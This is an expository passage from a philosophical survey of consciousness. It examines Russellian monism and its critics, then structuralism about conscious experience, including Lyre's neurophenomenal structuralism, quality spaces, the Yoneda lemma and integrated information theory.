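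Russell compared physics with arithmetic. Giuseppe Peano had derived arithmetic from five assumptions about three undefined ideas. Russell pointed out that these assumptions hold for any endless series similar to 0, 1, 2 and so on. If we substitute 100, 200, 300 and so on for the numbers and reinterpret "plus" to suit, every theorem stays true. The assumptions therefore specify a structure without specifying which things have it. Russell thought physics likewise reveals "only certain mathematical characteristics of the material with which it deals" and leaves the intrinsic character of that material open. Percepts are the exception, because people know them by having them. Newman soon objected that a claim about pure structure has almost no content, and Russell conceded the point. But Elkind and Shipley argue that Russell had relied on more than pure structure all along, since he believed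 that people directly experience relations of space and time that also hold between unperceived events.

Russell held that minds and physical objects are different groupings of the same events. If cameras all over the world photographed the night sky at the same moment, we could collect every image of Sirius from all the photographs, or all the images of stars on a single photograph. The images of Sirius together would be what Russell, in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), called the "appearances" of one thing at one time, and on his theory the physical star is a group of this kind. The images on a single photograph form a perspective, which is how the world appears from one place. A camera has a perspective without being conscious, and in *The Ultimate Constituents of Matter* Russell allowed for perspectives that nobody perceives. But if the place is a living brain, the events there can be someone's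 experience of the sky. That person's percept of Sirius belongs both to the group of appearances that makes up the star and to the person's perspective.

This seems to put the percept in two places at once. In *My Philosophical Development*, Russell (1959) replied that we associate three places with any percept: where the thing is, where the perceiver is, and where the percept lies in relation to the perceiver's other percepts. Sirius may be at the top left of someone's visual field while the person is in a garden and the star is light years away. He thought that confusing these places had caused most of the puzzles about mind and matter.

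Williams (2024), in *Reframing the Mind-Body Picture*, turns Russell's construction into a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A physical object is the set of arrows leaving an event, and a perspective is the set of arrows arriving at one. Suppose there are only three events, a, b and c, and a causes both b and c.

| Event | Arrows leaving it (physical object) | Arrows arriving at it (perspective) |
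|---|---|---|
| a | a→b and a→c | none |
| b | none | a→b |
| c | none | a→c |

If we ignore empty groups, sorting the arrows by source gives one group of two, while sorting them by target gives two groups of one. The groupings contain the same arrows but are not isomorphic, because one group cannot be paired one-to-one with two. If the arrows instead ran in a circle, from a to b, b to c and c to a, each grouping would have three groups of one, and the two would be isomorphic. So whether two groupings of the same facts are isomorphic depends on the pattern of causes.

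Mind and matter can therefore have a common basis without sharing a structure. In Russell's construction, each arrow belongs to one object and one perspective, so objects and perspectives intersect rather than run in parallel as Spinoza's bodies and ideas do.

### Eddington's pointer readings

The astrophysicist Arthur Eddington reached a similar view of physics by thinking about measurement. In *The Nature of the Physical World*, Eddington (1928) imagined an examination question about an elephant sliding down a grassy hill. To calculate the answer, students must replace the elephant with a mass of two tons, which is a reading on a weighing machine, and the hill with an angle, which is a reading on a protractor. The answer is a reading on a watch. Physics connects these readings, but it does not describe what Eddington called their background, which includes whatever slid down the hill.

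Eddington thought his own brain was the one exception. Instruments could take readings of it too, but he knew something about the background of those readings because he was conscious. He expected the background of other readings to be continuous with this one, though not always to have "the more specialized attributes of consciousness". He thought it silly to assume that the background was incompatible with thought and then wonder where thought came from.

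This is weak as a generalisation, because it extends what is true of one brain to all matter, and brains are very unusual matter. It works better as a reply to someone who believes physics has shown that the intrinsic nature of matter is quite unlike experience. If Eddington was right about pointer readings, physics gives us no information about that nature, and so no reason to think it is unlike experience.

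### Three theses about mass, charge and consciousness

Chalmers introduced the name "Russellian monism" in 1997. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* divides the view into three theses. The first, structuralism about physics, holds that physics describes only the world's spatiotemporal structure and its dynamics, meaning the changes in that structure. An electron's mass, for example, determines how much it accelerates when a given force acts on it, and its charge determines how strongly it attracts protons and repels other electrons. Physicists also identify forces by the accelerations they produce, so physics describes what mass and charge do without describing what they are.

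"Structure" has a narrower meaning here than in mathematics. Standing next to someone who is in pain is a relation, but no Russellian monist thinks that physics describes it. Alter and Nagasawa, in *What is Russellian Monism?*, therefore propose restricting the word to causal and spatiotemporal structure. They add that experiences have structure too, as when the notes of a scale sound higher and higher. Russellian monists claim only that there is more to an experience than its structure.

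Realism about quiddities is the thesis that something underlies the structure physics describes. According to Russellian monists, just as a ball rolls because it is round, an electron attracts protons because of some further property that physics does not describe. This thesis does not follow from structuralism about physics. James Ladyman and Don Ross hold that there is only structure. Russellian monists reply that such a world would have no substance or qualities. This reply relies on the intuition that relations need something to relate, and it gives little reason to accept quiddities to someone who lacks that intuition.

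The remaining thesis is that quiddities are relevant to consciousness. Most Russellian monists mean that quiddities constitute phenomenal properties, either alone or together with structure. This too is an extra step, since a dualist could agree that electrons have a hidden nature but deny that it has anything to do with experience.

### What the quiddities might be

Panpsychist Russellian monists take quiddities to be phenomenal properties. Proponents include Grover Maxwell, Gregg Rosenberg, Galen Strawson, Philip Goff and Hedda Hassel Mørch. On their view there is something it is like to be an electron, though probably very little. Rosenberg compares the feelings that might accompany interactions between atoms to fireflies flickering in the night. In Goff's later version, the basic experiences belong to the universe as a whole. Panpsychists can at least say what kind of property a quiddity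 is, because everyone is familiar with experience. But many philosophers find the view incredible, and John Searle has called it absurd.

Panprotopsychists avoid saying that electrons are conscious by taking quiddities to be protophenomenal properties, which are not experiences individually but can together constitute experience. Chalmers has done most to develop this version, although he does not commit to it and takes dualism about as seriously as Russellian monism. Almost any materialist could accept this definition, because the electrical properties of neurons are not experiences and materialists think that together they constitute experiences. Chalmers therefore adds that protophenomenal properties are not structural, and that one could derive truths about experience a priori from truths about them, perhaps combined with truths about structure.

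Daniel Stoljar, Barbara Montero and Derk Pereboom have defended a physicalist version. They count quiddities as physical because ordinary physical objects such as rocks have them, even if no physical theory mentions them. Pereboom has looked for candidates in the history of philosophy. One is solidity as John Locke understood it, the property that explains why bodies tend to keep each other out. Others are the prime matter of the Aristotelians and causal powers that are more than mere tendencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, however, that Mary could apparently learn all about these causal powers in her black-and-white room. If so, they are the wrong kind of property to explain what she is missing.

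On the neutral version, quiddities underlie both the mental and the physical but are neither. Russell is the usual example of someone who held this view, and Thomas Nagel has suggested something similar. The neutral version resembles the compositional view that Atmanspacher contrasts with his own.

These versions overlap, since a protophenomenal property may also count as physical or neutral. Some versions are dualist. A view on which phenomenal quiddities and physical structure are equally basic has two fundamental kinds of property, and Alter and Nagasawa admit that it is monistic in name only.

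### One answer to two problems

The main argument for Russellian monism is that it solves two problems with one assumption. Philosophers of science ask what, if anything, has the structure that physics describes. Philosophers of mind ask how consciousness fits into a world of physical causes. Alter and Nagasawa compare this to an employer with a vacancy and an applicant looking for work. Russellian monists answer both questions by proposing that consciousness or its components ground the structure of physics, and so have a role in nature.

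Suppose someone takes an aspirin because of a headache. Events in the person's brain and muscles seem to be enough to cause the person to reach for the aspirin. If the headache is something beyond those events, then either the movement has two sufficient causes or the headache does nothing. A traditional physicalist avoids this dilemma by identifying the headache with a brain state, but then has to explain why no description of the brain state seems to capture how the headache feels. A Russellian monist can say that the headache consists of the brain state's quiddities, perhaps together with its structure. The headache is then not an extra cause, because the brain state already has its powers in virtue of its quiddities.

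This works only if quiddities constitute the headache. Some Russellian monists hold instead that quiddities cause experiences, through laws that do not follow from physics. On that view, the headache is again something extra, and its defenders face the same problem as dualists.

The argument also assumes that both problems are real. If Ladyman and Ross are right, structure needs no further ground. And if it does need one, that ground might have no connection with consciousness. Russellian monists connect the two for the sake of economy. Stoljar, in *Four Kinds of Russellian Monism*, describes the attraction as the hope of a theory as elegant as materialism and as comprehensive as dualism. Economy counts somewhat in the theory's favour, but so far the theory is more of an outline than an explanation, because nobody can say which quiddity underlies charge or how countless quiddities combine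 into one headache. Critics also doubt that a quiddity's particular character makes any causal difference if another quiddity could have grounded the same behaviour.

### Structural duplicates and full duplicates

Russellian monism also offers a reply to the two thought experiments against physicalism. The zombie world is supposed to be physically identical to ours, and a Russellian monist points out that "physically identical" can mean two things.

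| World | Causal and spatiotemporal structure | Quiddities | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our world | ours | ours | present |
| Structural zombie world | same as ours | different or absent | absent |
| Full zombie world | same as ours | same as ours | absent |

The reply then goes as follows.

1. People who imagine a zombie world imagine particles with the same masses, charges, positions and movements as ours. They are imagining a structural duplicate.
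2. Suppose that a structural zombie world is conceivable, and even possible. Then structure does not necessitate consciousness, as Russellian monists already believe.
3. This does not refute physicalists who count quiddities as physical. To refute them, the argument needs a full zombie world.
4. We know too little about quiddities to claim that a full zombie world is conceivable. Someone who understood them might see at once that they bring consciousness with them.

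Stoljar illustrates the last step with a very large box of fruit. We know the box contains citrus fruit but not what else is in it. Someone says they can conceive of a box that is identical to this one in every respect and yet contains no apples. They have not conceived of such a box, because for all they know this one is full of apples. At most they have conceived of a box that contains citrus fruit and no apples.

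The reply shows that the zombie argument fails to refute Russellian physicalism, but it does not show that full zombies are inconceivable. It also relies on our ignorance of quiddities, which prevents us from confirming the theory. Panpsychists rely less on this ignorance, because if quiddities are experiences, any world with the same quiddities as ours must contain experience. It does not obviously follow that the people in that world would have headaches, since the experience might belong only to their particles.

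Lectures on a black-and-white screen can teach Mary every structural truth about colour vision, but if they leave out the quiddities, she does not learn every physical truth. A Russellian physicalist therefore rejects Jackson's first premise, that if physicalism is true, she would have nothing left to learn. When Mary first sees red, she may learn a physical truth that the lectures could not teach her.

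Alter and Nagasawa describe another option, which is to grant that Mary knows every physical truth physics can state and still defend physicalism. The word "charge" may refer to a quiddity even if reflecting on the word would never reveal this. The facts that physicists state would then necessitate what red looks like, although nobody could derive it from their statements. Russellian monists who are not physicalists need neither option, because they can accept Jackson's conclusion.

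Strawson and Goff use the Mary thought experiment against panprotopsychism, arguing that if her lecturers added a course on protophenomenal properties, she would still not know what red looks like. Torin Alter replies that this begs the question, because colourless scientific language can express every structural truth but perhaps not every truth about protophenomenal properties, which are not structural. The reply is consistent, but it makes protophenomenal properties rather strange. Mary's textbooks could not fully describe them, just as they could not describe the look of red, yet nobody experiences protophenomenal properties.

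### Grounds and aspects

Dual-aspect monists usually treat the mental and the physical as equally basic, whereas Russellian monists believe in a one-way dependence. An electron attracts protons because it has a certain quiddity, not the other way around. If quiddities are mental or protomental, the mental or protomental is more basic than the physical.

*Structure & Quality* (Williams 2025) describes toy models that illustrate the contrast. One is a grid of cells in which the colour of each cell encodes which cells in its immediate neighbourhood are active. We can predict what the grid will do from either the pattern of active cells or the colours, and once we know the code we can recover each description from the other. This resembles two aspects, neither more fundamental than the other. In another model, the state of the system is a set of colours, and only those with some blue in them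 appear as active points on a line. The colours therefore determine the points, but not vice versa. This is closer to Russellian monism, except that the points alone are not enough to predict what the system will do, whereas a Russellian monist can accept that structural laws are enough to predict the behaviour of matter.

This difference changes what it means for mind and matter to share a structure. A dual-aspect monist has two descriptions and has to explain why they match. A Russellian monist holds that there is one structure, the one physics describes, and that experience or its ingredients have it. This makes the match less surprising, but it also leads us to expect experience to be as complex as the brain process it underlies, and a headache does not seem to have billions of parts.

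The views also differ about reduction. Russellian monists deny that experience can be derived from physical structure or grounded in structure alone. But most of them hold that quiddities, perhaps together with structure, ground human experience, and a panprotopsychist of Chalmers's kind adds that someone who knew enough about the quiddities could derive it. Russellian monists therefore reject the reduction of experience to physical structure, whereas Spinoza rejected any explanation of thought through something other than thought.

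In *How to Understand Russellian Panpsychism*, Hashemi (2024) argues that the panpsychist version of Russellian monism is best understood as dual-aspect monism. Hashemi wants it to be a genuine monism distinct from physicalism, dualism and idealism. If phenomenal and physical properties are equally fundamental, the view is a form of dualism. If only phenomenal properties are fundamental, it is a form of idealism and faces the problem of consciousness in reverse, because the panpsychist has to derive space and time from experience instead of deriving experience from physical structure. Nobody has shown how an arrangement of experiences could obey relativity's equation for space-time intervals.

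Hashemi proposes instead that each basic property has a single essence with two aspects. An aspect is a way of correctly conceiving and describing the essence, not a further thing or property. Hashemi compares this to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit, but admits that the comparison is imperfect, because someone who sees the whole rabbit has enough information to work out the duck. No amount of reasoning, however, leads from the physical aspect of a property to its mental aspect.

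The criticism of idealism has some force, but the alternative has its own problems. Russellian monism was meant to explain what has the structure that physics describes. If structure and experience are two correct ways of conceiving one essence, experience no longer grounds structure, and we need to know what kind of essence could have both aspects. Hashemi calls it "phental" but doesn't explain what that is. In a note, Hashemi suggests that one side could provide the basis for the other while both remained fundamental, perhaps to different degrees, but that would bring back the inequality that the language of aspects was supposed to remove. Hashemi also changes the reply to the zombie argument, allowing that we can coherently conceive of a zombie world but holding that it may still be impossible. Many traditional physicalists say the same, so the theory would no longer be distinctive on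 this point, though being distinctive is no reason to think a theory true.

### Russellian monism without structuralism about physics

Some critics, including Alyssa Ney and Eric Hiddleston, have argued that Russellian monism is in trouble because of problems with structuralism about physics, the claim that physics describes only structure. In *Russellian Monism and Structuralism About Physics*, Alter and Pereboom (2021) reply that Russellian monism does not depend on that claim. They argue that it requires only that some of the properties physics describes are structural, that quiddities ground them, and that quiddities constitute consciousness.

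Alter and Pereboom consider three forms of structuralism about physics: that descriptions in physics express only structural truths, that we can learn only structural truths from them, and that the things physicists posit are wholly structural. If a future physics described the intrinsic nature of quiddities, the first two claims would be false, but quiddities would still exist and could still constitute experience. Many Russellian monists already reject the third claim, because they think that mass and charge are quiddities and that physicists describe what these quiddities dispose things to do. Russellian monism implies only that if physics describes nothing but structure, then there is more to the world than physics describes.

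Their argument successfully separates a theory of consciousness from a theory of physics. The reply to the zombie argument still works, because a world that duplicates our structure could differ from ours in its quiddities whether or not physicists can describe them. Mary's case is harder, because if a future physics described the quiddities, her lecturers could presumably read her the descriptions. A Russellian physicalist would then have to say either that she could work out what red looks like before leaving the room or that she could not fully understand the descriptions while inside it. So the reply to Jackson still depends on a limit to what someone can learn from black-and-white lectures, even if not on a limit to physics.

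### Kind's objection

Kind, in *Pessimism about Russellian Monism*, accepts that some version of the view may be true but denies that it gets beyond the old dispute between dualists and physicalists. She argues first that the four versions reduce to two. Protophenomenal properties are by definition not phenomenal, so they must be either neutral or physical. Neutral quiddities belong to the intrinsic nature of physical objects, and this is the only reason for calling the physicalist version's quiddities physical, so the neutral and physicalist versions are not distinct. This leaves only phenomenal and non-phenomenal quiddities. Using a word other than "physical" for the non-phenomenal ones would not change this division.

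Kind then imagines a dualist who is convinced that consciousness is fundamental but cannot explain how it moves bodies. This dualist becomes a Russellian monist and takes quiddities to be phenomenal. A physicalist who is convinced that consciousness is not fundamental, but has no answer to the zombie argument, also becomes a Russellian monist but takes quiddities to be non-phenomenal. The two disagree as much as ever about whether consciousness is part of the fundamental nature of reality, even though they seem to have arrived at the same theory. Kind concludes that "we are thus essentially back where we started".

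Alter and Sam Coleman reply that Russellian monism was never meant to settle whether consciousness is fundamental. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they regard it as a framework for discussing that question more productively than traditional dualists or physicalists could. This concedes Kind's main point, which matters to anyone who was promised a solution. But the two converts in her stories now agree that experience does not follow from physical structure and that whatever constitutes experience also underlies mass and charge. They still disagree about the character of the quiddities. The zombie argument cannot settle that disagreement, because both accept what it shows about structure, and brain scans cannot settle it either if they reveal only more structure.

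## Structuralism about consciousness: the view that experience is nothing but structure

Dual-aspect monists and Russellian monists agree that an experience has a character that a description of its relations would leave out. Structuralists about consciousness deny this. They accept that experience and brain activity correspond, and most expect the two to share a structure. But they think that describing how orange compares with every other colour completely describes how orange looks. If they are right, we don't need quiddities to explain anything further about experience.

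### A method and a claim about what exists

Lee and Fink's *Structuralism in the Science of Consciousness* defines structuralism broadly as research that aims mainly to investigate the structures of conscious experience. It distinguishes two stronger positions. Methodological structuralists think science gives us knowledge only of the structural features of consciousness. Ontic structuralists think there is nothing more to consciousness than structure. This second position, which other philosophers call metaphysical structuralism, is the rival of the two monisms. A Russellian monist can accept the methodological position, however, since Russell and Eddington held a similar view of physics.

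Neuroscientists have usually looked for the neural basis of consciousness by comparing cases in which people consciously see something with cases in which they may not. As Lukas Kob explains in *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, research groups have drawn this contrast in different ways and arrived at divergent theories. To address this problem, structuralists instead compare conscious experiences with one another and look for brain activity with the same pattern of similarities.

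Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, turned this idea into a test. Brain activity can reliably accompany an experience without being its basis, for example when both have the same cause. They propose that activity is a proper correlate of a domain of experience only if it preserves the similarities and differences within that domain. Parmesan smells more like vomit than like mint, so the activity underlying smell should differ less between parmesan and vomit than between parmesan and mint. Fink, Kob and Lyre are sympathetic to metaphysical structuralism, but their test does not depend on it.

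The metaphysical position is much more controversial. Negro (2025) opposes it in *Three arguments against metaphysical structuralism in consciousness research*, while Holger Lyre has given one of its fullest defences.

### Orange as a place among the colours

Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, assumes that every experience is "fully individuated by its place" in a quality space, meaning that its place alone distinguishes it from every other experience. He follows the philosopher Austen Clark, who suggested that we could at best define orange as a reddish yellow, equally similar to red and to yellow, complementary to turquoise, and so on. The definitions of red, yellow and turquoise would take the same form. Lyre concludes that the look of orange is a relational property, even though it seems intrinsic.

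Lyre bases part of his case on the nervous system. Sense organs respond to changes, and neurons pass these on as differences in the rate or timing of their firing. If someone cools one hand, warms the other and then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels warm to the cool hand and cool to the warm one. Both sensations may be accurate, because each hand registers how the water differs from its own earlier temperature. Lyre also argues that if colour qualities were intrinsic and unrelated, we could not explain why orange looks more like red than like blue.

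The argument from similarity is weak, because intrinsic properties need not be unrelated. Two stones can be close in mass because of the mass each has, and two colours could be similar because of what each is like. The facts about neurons explain how the brain gets its information, but not what the resulting experience consists in. Lyre himself says he has no proof of structuralism and no decisive argument against its rival.

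Something can also have a unique place in a structure and still be more than that place. A postal address distinguishes a house from every other house, but it doesn't specify what the house is made of. Fink and colleagues attribute a similar thought to the philosophers they call intrinsicalists, who hold that relations may help us identify an experience but do not give it its character. Kleiner counts structuralism about a domain as true if and only if the domain passes his automorphism test. But passing the test would not establish metaphysical structuralism, because it would not rule out that experiences are more than their places in the structure.

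A structuralist can reply by asking what the bricks are in the case of colour. We can go into a house and describe it, but someone who tries to say how orange looks will usually offer another comparison. The challenge is fair, and nobody has yet met it with a description. However, words for colours work by comparison, so the failure may be due to the limits of language, and Russellian monists would expect it too.

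Another common objection is that relations need things to relate. Kristjan Loorits's *Structural qualia* describes a widely held view that any object of natural science that stands in relations can itself be analysed in relational terms. A structuralist can extend this view to experience and hold that whatever stands in the relations is itself more structure. The analysis may then go on forever, which Leibniz thought unacceptable but many structuralists find acceptable. But nobody has carried out even one step of this analysis for a simple experienced quality such as orange.

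Lyre accepts that structuralism makes experience holistic. If the place of each colour depends on all the others, a change anywhere in the space can affect every colour in it. He predicts that people with red–green colour blindness experience all colours, including blue, differently than others do. Similarly, he holds that as people age and stop hearing the highest pitches, a pitch that once sounded high comes to sound very high, usually without their noticing. The prediction about colour blindness is hard to test directly, because similarity judgements can show that the two colour spaces differ, which everyone accepts, but not whether blue itself looks different.

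### Choosing a quality space

If the look of orange consists in a place in a structure, we need to know which structure. Kleiner argues that the usual ways of constructing quality spaces mix features of experience, features of the laboratory procedure and additions researchers make for mathematical convenience.

In Clark's method, people judge whether one colour is more like a reference colour than another. Their answers give an order of similarity, which Kleiner thinks is largely grounded in experience. Researchers then place the colours in a Euclidean space so that the distances reproduce the order. This adds infinitely many points that no one has tested, and exact distances that correspond to nothing in the experiences. In the philosopher David Rosenthal's method, researchers vary a stimulus until someone just notices a difference, and measure the distance between two colours by counting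 such steps. But to vary a stimulus, researchers must first decide which stimuli are next to each other, and a different decision can produce a different space. When Kleiner raised this, Rosenthal answered that physical reality has only one correct arrangement of stimuli. Kleiner accepts this in theory but doubts that anyone could use it in a laboratory.

Methodological structuralists can manage this problem by choosing whichever space is most useful for a given experiment. Metaphysical structuralists cannot, because the look of orange cannot consist in exact distances that come from a computer program. They could use only the order of similarity, which is better grounded, but a less detailed structure is more likely to have symmetries and so less likely to give every colour its own place.

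### A many-to-one mapping

Lyre's other main assumption is that the structure of the brain mirrors the structure of experience. More precisely, he claims that there is a surjective homomorphism from neural states to experiences. "Surjective" means that every experience has at least one neural state that maps to it. The mapping isn't an isomorphism, because several neural states may map to the same experience.

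In the earlier example, brain states a, b and c went with red, orange and yellow. Suppose another state, d, also goes with red and fires much like b. The mapping from the four states to the three colours still covers every colour, and states that fire alike still go with colours that look close, but both a and d now go with red. Lyre wants to allow this because brains change as people learn and develop, and because different brains can realise the same colour space. He does not allow the opposite case, in which one neural state goes with two experiences.

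Lyre's formal definition of a homomorphism is too weak for this purpose. It requires only that similar neural states correspond to similar experiences. If no two colour states in a brain fire alike, the mapping satisfies the definition automatically, because there is no neural similarity to preserve, yet nothing in the firing corresponds to the closeness of red and orange. For the brain to mirror experience, Lyre also needs the converse, that colours that look close have neural states that fire alike. He can add this condition and keep the mapping many-to-one, but it makes the theory more demanding.

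Kleiner adds that a mapping from brain to experience has to ignore many neural states and relations, because the brain has so much more structure than experience. But if we can ignore whatever doesn't fit, we can always find a suitable mapping, and the claim that one exists becomes empty. Kleiner therefore prefers a mapping from experience to the brain.

### How the mapping becomes a reduction

Many philosophers think that if different physical states can realise the same mental state, the mental state cannot be identical with any of them. Lyre uses an argument by Lawrence Shapiro to resist this conclusion. If the realisers share the properties that matter causally, they are not really different realisers. If they share few or none, no interesting laws apply to all of them, and the mental state is not a genuine kind. Lyre thinks that pain in general may be an example of the second case.

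Lyre argues that colour experience is more like a harmonic oscillator. Pendulums, springs and some electrical circuits are made of different things, but the same equation describes them all because they share certain relational properties. Similarly, if two brains realise the same colour space, their neural states must share the relations that make up that space. Lyre can then identify experiencing orange with having the shared relational property. By the standards set out earlier, this is reduction by identity, and it does not require deriving the look of orange by reasoning alone.

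Structuralism requires more than a match between experience and the brain, because most dualists also believe that experience varies with the brain. Lyre therefore assumes that experience depends on the brain with metaphysical necessity, so that experience could not differ without a neural difference, whatever the laws of nature. He admits that his only argument for this assumption is that it suits the physicalist spirit of the theory.

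Lyre then adapts Jaegwon Kim's version of the problem of the headache and the aspirin, in which a nonphysical mental state has nothing left to cause. He thinks mirroring strengthens the argument, because any causal relations among experiences are already present in the neural structure, so the phenomenal structure "plays no causal role at all".

The conclusion that experience is idle fits badly with the identity Lyre wants between experience and neural structure. If an experience of orange is a certain neural structure, it has all of that structure's effects. An idle experience would have to be something other than the neural structure, as some dualists have long believed. The argument rests mostly on the assumption of metaphysical necessity, which a dualist rejects. Lyre gives a coherent account of how a physicalist can interpret matching structures, but the match itself does not favour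 physicalism.

Lyre acknowledges that the theory is meant to explain why an experience is of red and not of green, but not why there is any experience at all. A paint company's colour chart may reproduce much of the structure of colour space, but nobody supposes that the chart sees red. Lyre answers that seeing red requires both a place in colour space and some general mechanism of consciousness, which another theory has to supply. One candidate is the global workspace, a proposed system that makes information available throughout the brain. He concludes that structuralism can help with the hard problem of consciousness but never fully solve it. He also concedes that he cannot rule out the bare metaphysical possibility that experiences have qualities that their relations do not fix.

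### Matching without explaining

Kleiner has a more general worry about theories of this kind. A structure-preserving mapping presupposes a structure on each side, so we cannot use it to determine which structure experience has. Most accounts of scientific explanation also require information about what would have happened if things had been different. A mapping pairs the points of one given structure with those of another, so on its own it does not show how experience would have changed if the brain had been different.

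He compares the brain to a computer running a game. The code determines every detail of the landscape on the screen, but it consists mostly of definitions of objects and their properties and is not structured like the landscape. The physical basis of an experience could likewise determine the experience's structure without sharing it. If so, it would be a mistake to search the brain for patterns that match the experience.

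The worry is justified for a mapping that researchers find after the fact. But a structuralist could propose a law, for example that the dissimilarity of any two colours always equals a specified measure of the difference between the firing patterns they evoke. We could then predict how the experience would change if the firing changed. The structuralist would have to fix the neural measure in advance and apply it to new cases. Without a separate argument for identity, the law would still link two things. Kleiner also stresses that using mathematics to describe experience does not commit anyone to structuralism or physicalism. Idealists and dual-aspect monists can use the same mathematical spaces.

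### What the rest of the brain does with the match

Even a perfect match between a brain area and a quality space may be irrelevant to experience. Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, start from the fact that quality spaces come from people's reports. If reports reveal the structure of experience and some neural structure mirrors it, that neural structure must also shape the reports in a way that preserves the structure. Otherwise the match could be a coincidence, like Hilary Putnam's example of an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like Winston Churchill.

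They propose four criteria for deciding which neural structures are serious candidates.

| Criterion | What it requires | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Changing the structure makes a difference to later processing | Moving a neuron while keeping all its connections |
| Organisation | The difference is systematic, so that similar states have similar effects | A code in which one lantern means "by land" and two mean "by sea" |
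| Exploitation | Later processing actually uses the relations among the states | A process that keeps only the strongest signal |
| Contextualisation | The account includes the wider processing that settles what each dimension stands for | A two-dimensional pattern considered on its own |

The criterion of exploitation is the most damaging to a simple search for matches. In an area that represents colour, each colour produces a pattern of activity across many cells, and the patterns for similar colours overlap, so a researcher who records all the cells can recover the similarities. But if the next stage of processing picked out only the most active cell, orange would be just as different from red as from blue, and the similarities the researcher found would have no influence on what the person says or does. This is a realistic possibility, since vision scientists have proposed such a mechanism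 for colour.

Contextualisation raises a problem for metaphysical structuralism itself. We can arrange colours along two axes, from red to green and from blue to yellow, and emotions along two others, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to aroused. The neural activity for each could form the same two-dimensional structure. Paßler and Doerig conclude that what a pattern represents depends on its connections to the rest of the brain, and that with suitable rewiring the two groups of neurons could exchange roles. So if seeing orange differs from feeling excited, their positions in their local structures cannot fully account for the difference.

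A structuralist can respond by including more in the structure. Lyre already believes that no sense works in isolation. For example, dark surfaces become hotter in the sun than light ones, which connects colour with the feeling of warmth. This response is reasonable, but it changes the theory, because the look of orange no longer consists only in its relations to other colours and also depends on how the brain produces and uses the signal. That brings structuralism close to functionalism, the view that mental states consist in what they do.

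Paßler and Doerig's argument establishes more about evidence than about experience. They have good reason to say that reports could not confirm a neural structure that has no influence on them, but such a structure could still underlie an experience. Their argument about context concerns what neural activity represents, so a Russellian monist could accept all of it and hold that context determines which colour a state represents, but that how the colour looks depends on something more.

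### The Yoneda lemma

The neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya and his colleagues study experience through their Qualia Structure programme. They ask people to compare experiences rather than describe any one in detail. Comparison is often easier. Most people could say whether a dry red wine tastes more like a sweet red or a dry white, even if they could not describe any of the three. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, report that the programme's researchers justify this approach by appeal to the Yoneda lemma, a result in category theory, a branch of mathematics.

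A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Every object has an arrow to itself, and if there is an arrow from X to Y and another from Y to Z, they combine into an arrow from X to Z. Let Hom(X, A) be the collection of arrows from X to A. It follows from the lemma that if Hom(X, A) and Hom(X, B) correspond for every object X, in a way that respects the combining of arrows, then

A ≅ B,

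which means that A and B are isomorphic. In other words, an object's relations to all the objects in its category determine it up to isomorphism.

In one example, the objects are the positive and negative whole numbers, and there is an arrow from m to n whenever m divides n exactly. The arrows into 12 come from ±1, ±2, ±3, ±4, ±6 and ±12. Suppose that some number n has the same divisors as 12. Since 12 divides itself, it also divides n, and since n divides itself, it also divides 12. Only 12 and −12 both divide 12 and are divisible by it, so n is one of these. The arrows do not determine which, because 12 and −12 have the same divisors and divide the same numbers. They are isomorphic in this category, but they are different numbers.

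The same could be true of experiences. If two of them had identical relations to every other experience but differed in some further quality, they would be isomorphic, and the lemma would not rule out the difference. A structuralist may deny that there is such a quality, but the lemma does not imply this.

When we identified 12 by its divisors, we already knew which numbers those divisors were. If we erase all the labels and leave only the pattern of arrows, we can exchange the prime factors 2 and 3 throughout without changing the pattern. This swaps 12, which is 2 × 2 × 3, with 18, which is 3 × 3 × 2, so the pattern alone does not distinguish them, although they are not isomorphic. Similarly, someone who already knows what orange and pink look like might identify red by its relations to them, but Mary, in her black-and-white room, doesn't know what they look like. Metaphysical structuralism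 requires the unlabelled pattern to be enough to identify an experience. Whether it is depends on whether the space has any symmetries, which the lemma does not settle.

Applying the lemma to similarity also takes care, because "looks close to" does not combine as arrows must. Red looks close to orange, and orange to yellow, but red does not look close to yellow. Tsuchiya and his colleagues have used enriched categories, which can assign a degree of similarity to each pair of experiences. These fit the data better but still need labels.

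It is therefore best to treat sharing the same relations as necessary for two experiences to be the same, as Hendren and colleagues do. They also note that the programme's methods do not imply any particular metaphysics, although a stronger reading of the programme resembles ontic structural realism, the view that relations are more basic than the things they relate.

### Integrated information theory and intrinsic structure

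Hendren and colleagues, who include the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, defend a different kind of structuralism. According to Tononi's integrated information theory, "all quality is structure", but the structure lies within each experience, not in its relations to other experiences.

1. Introspection identifies properties that every experience has, which the theory calls axioms. One is integration. If we try to imagine an experience that is not unified, we end up imagining two experiences, each of which is unified.
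2. Each of these properties is translated into a causal property that a physical system must have in order to be conscious.
3. From a description of such a system, one calculates its cause–effect structure, or Φ-structure (Φ is the Greek letter phi). This consists of causal distinctions and the relations among them.
4. The theory then identifies the quality of the experience with the form of the Φ-structure, and the quantity of experience with its total integrated information, Φ.

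Hendren and colleagues argue that structure and intrinsic nature seem opposed only if we begin with matter, where physics gives us only relations, as Russell and Eddington argued. If we begin with an experience, such as reading a page, we find something both intrinsic and structured. The experience exists for itself, and it also has parts. The words have shapes and positions, the page seems to extend in space, and the reading takes time.

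Russellian monists can accept this without giving up their view. In Pereboom's terms, such a structure is only relatively intrinsic, like a ball's roundness. Russellian monists are looking for something absolutely intrinsic, and will ask whether the parts of an experience have a character of their own. The parts of a spatial experience may well have none, because the way a visual field seems extended could consist in how its regions contain and overlap one another. It is much less clear that the parts of a red patch could lack a character of their own, since each of them also looks red.

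Lyre calls Tononi's integrated information theory "the opposite of structuralism". He holds that what an experience of red is like depends on the other colours a person can experience, whereas Hendren and colleagues hold that it depends on the internal structure of the experience, and that this explains why red looks closer to orange than to blue. They suggest that this structure could also provide a foundation for the relations that Tsuchiya measures, and help with Newman's objection to claims about pure structure. The views also differ about physical systems. On Tononi's theory, two networks could respond identically to every input while only one was conscious, because their internal causes were organised differently.

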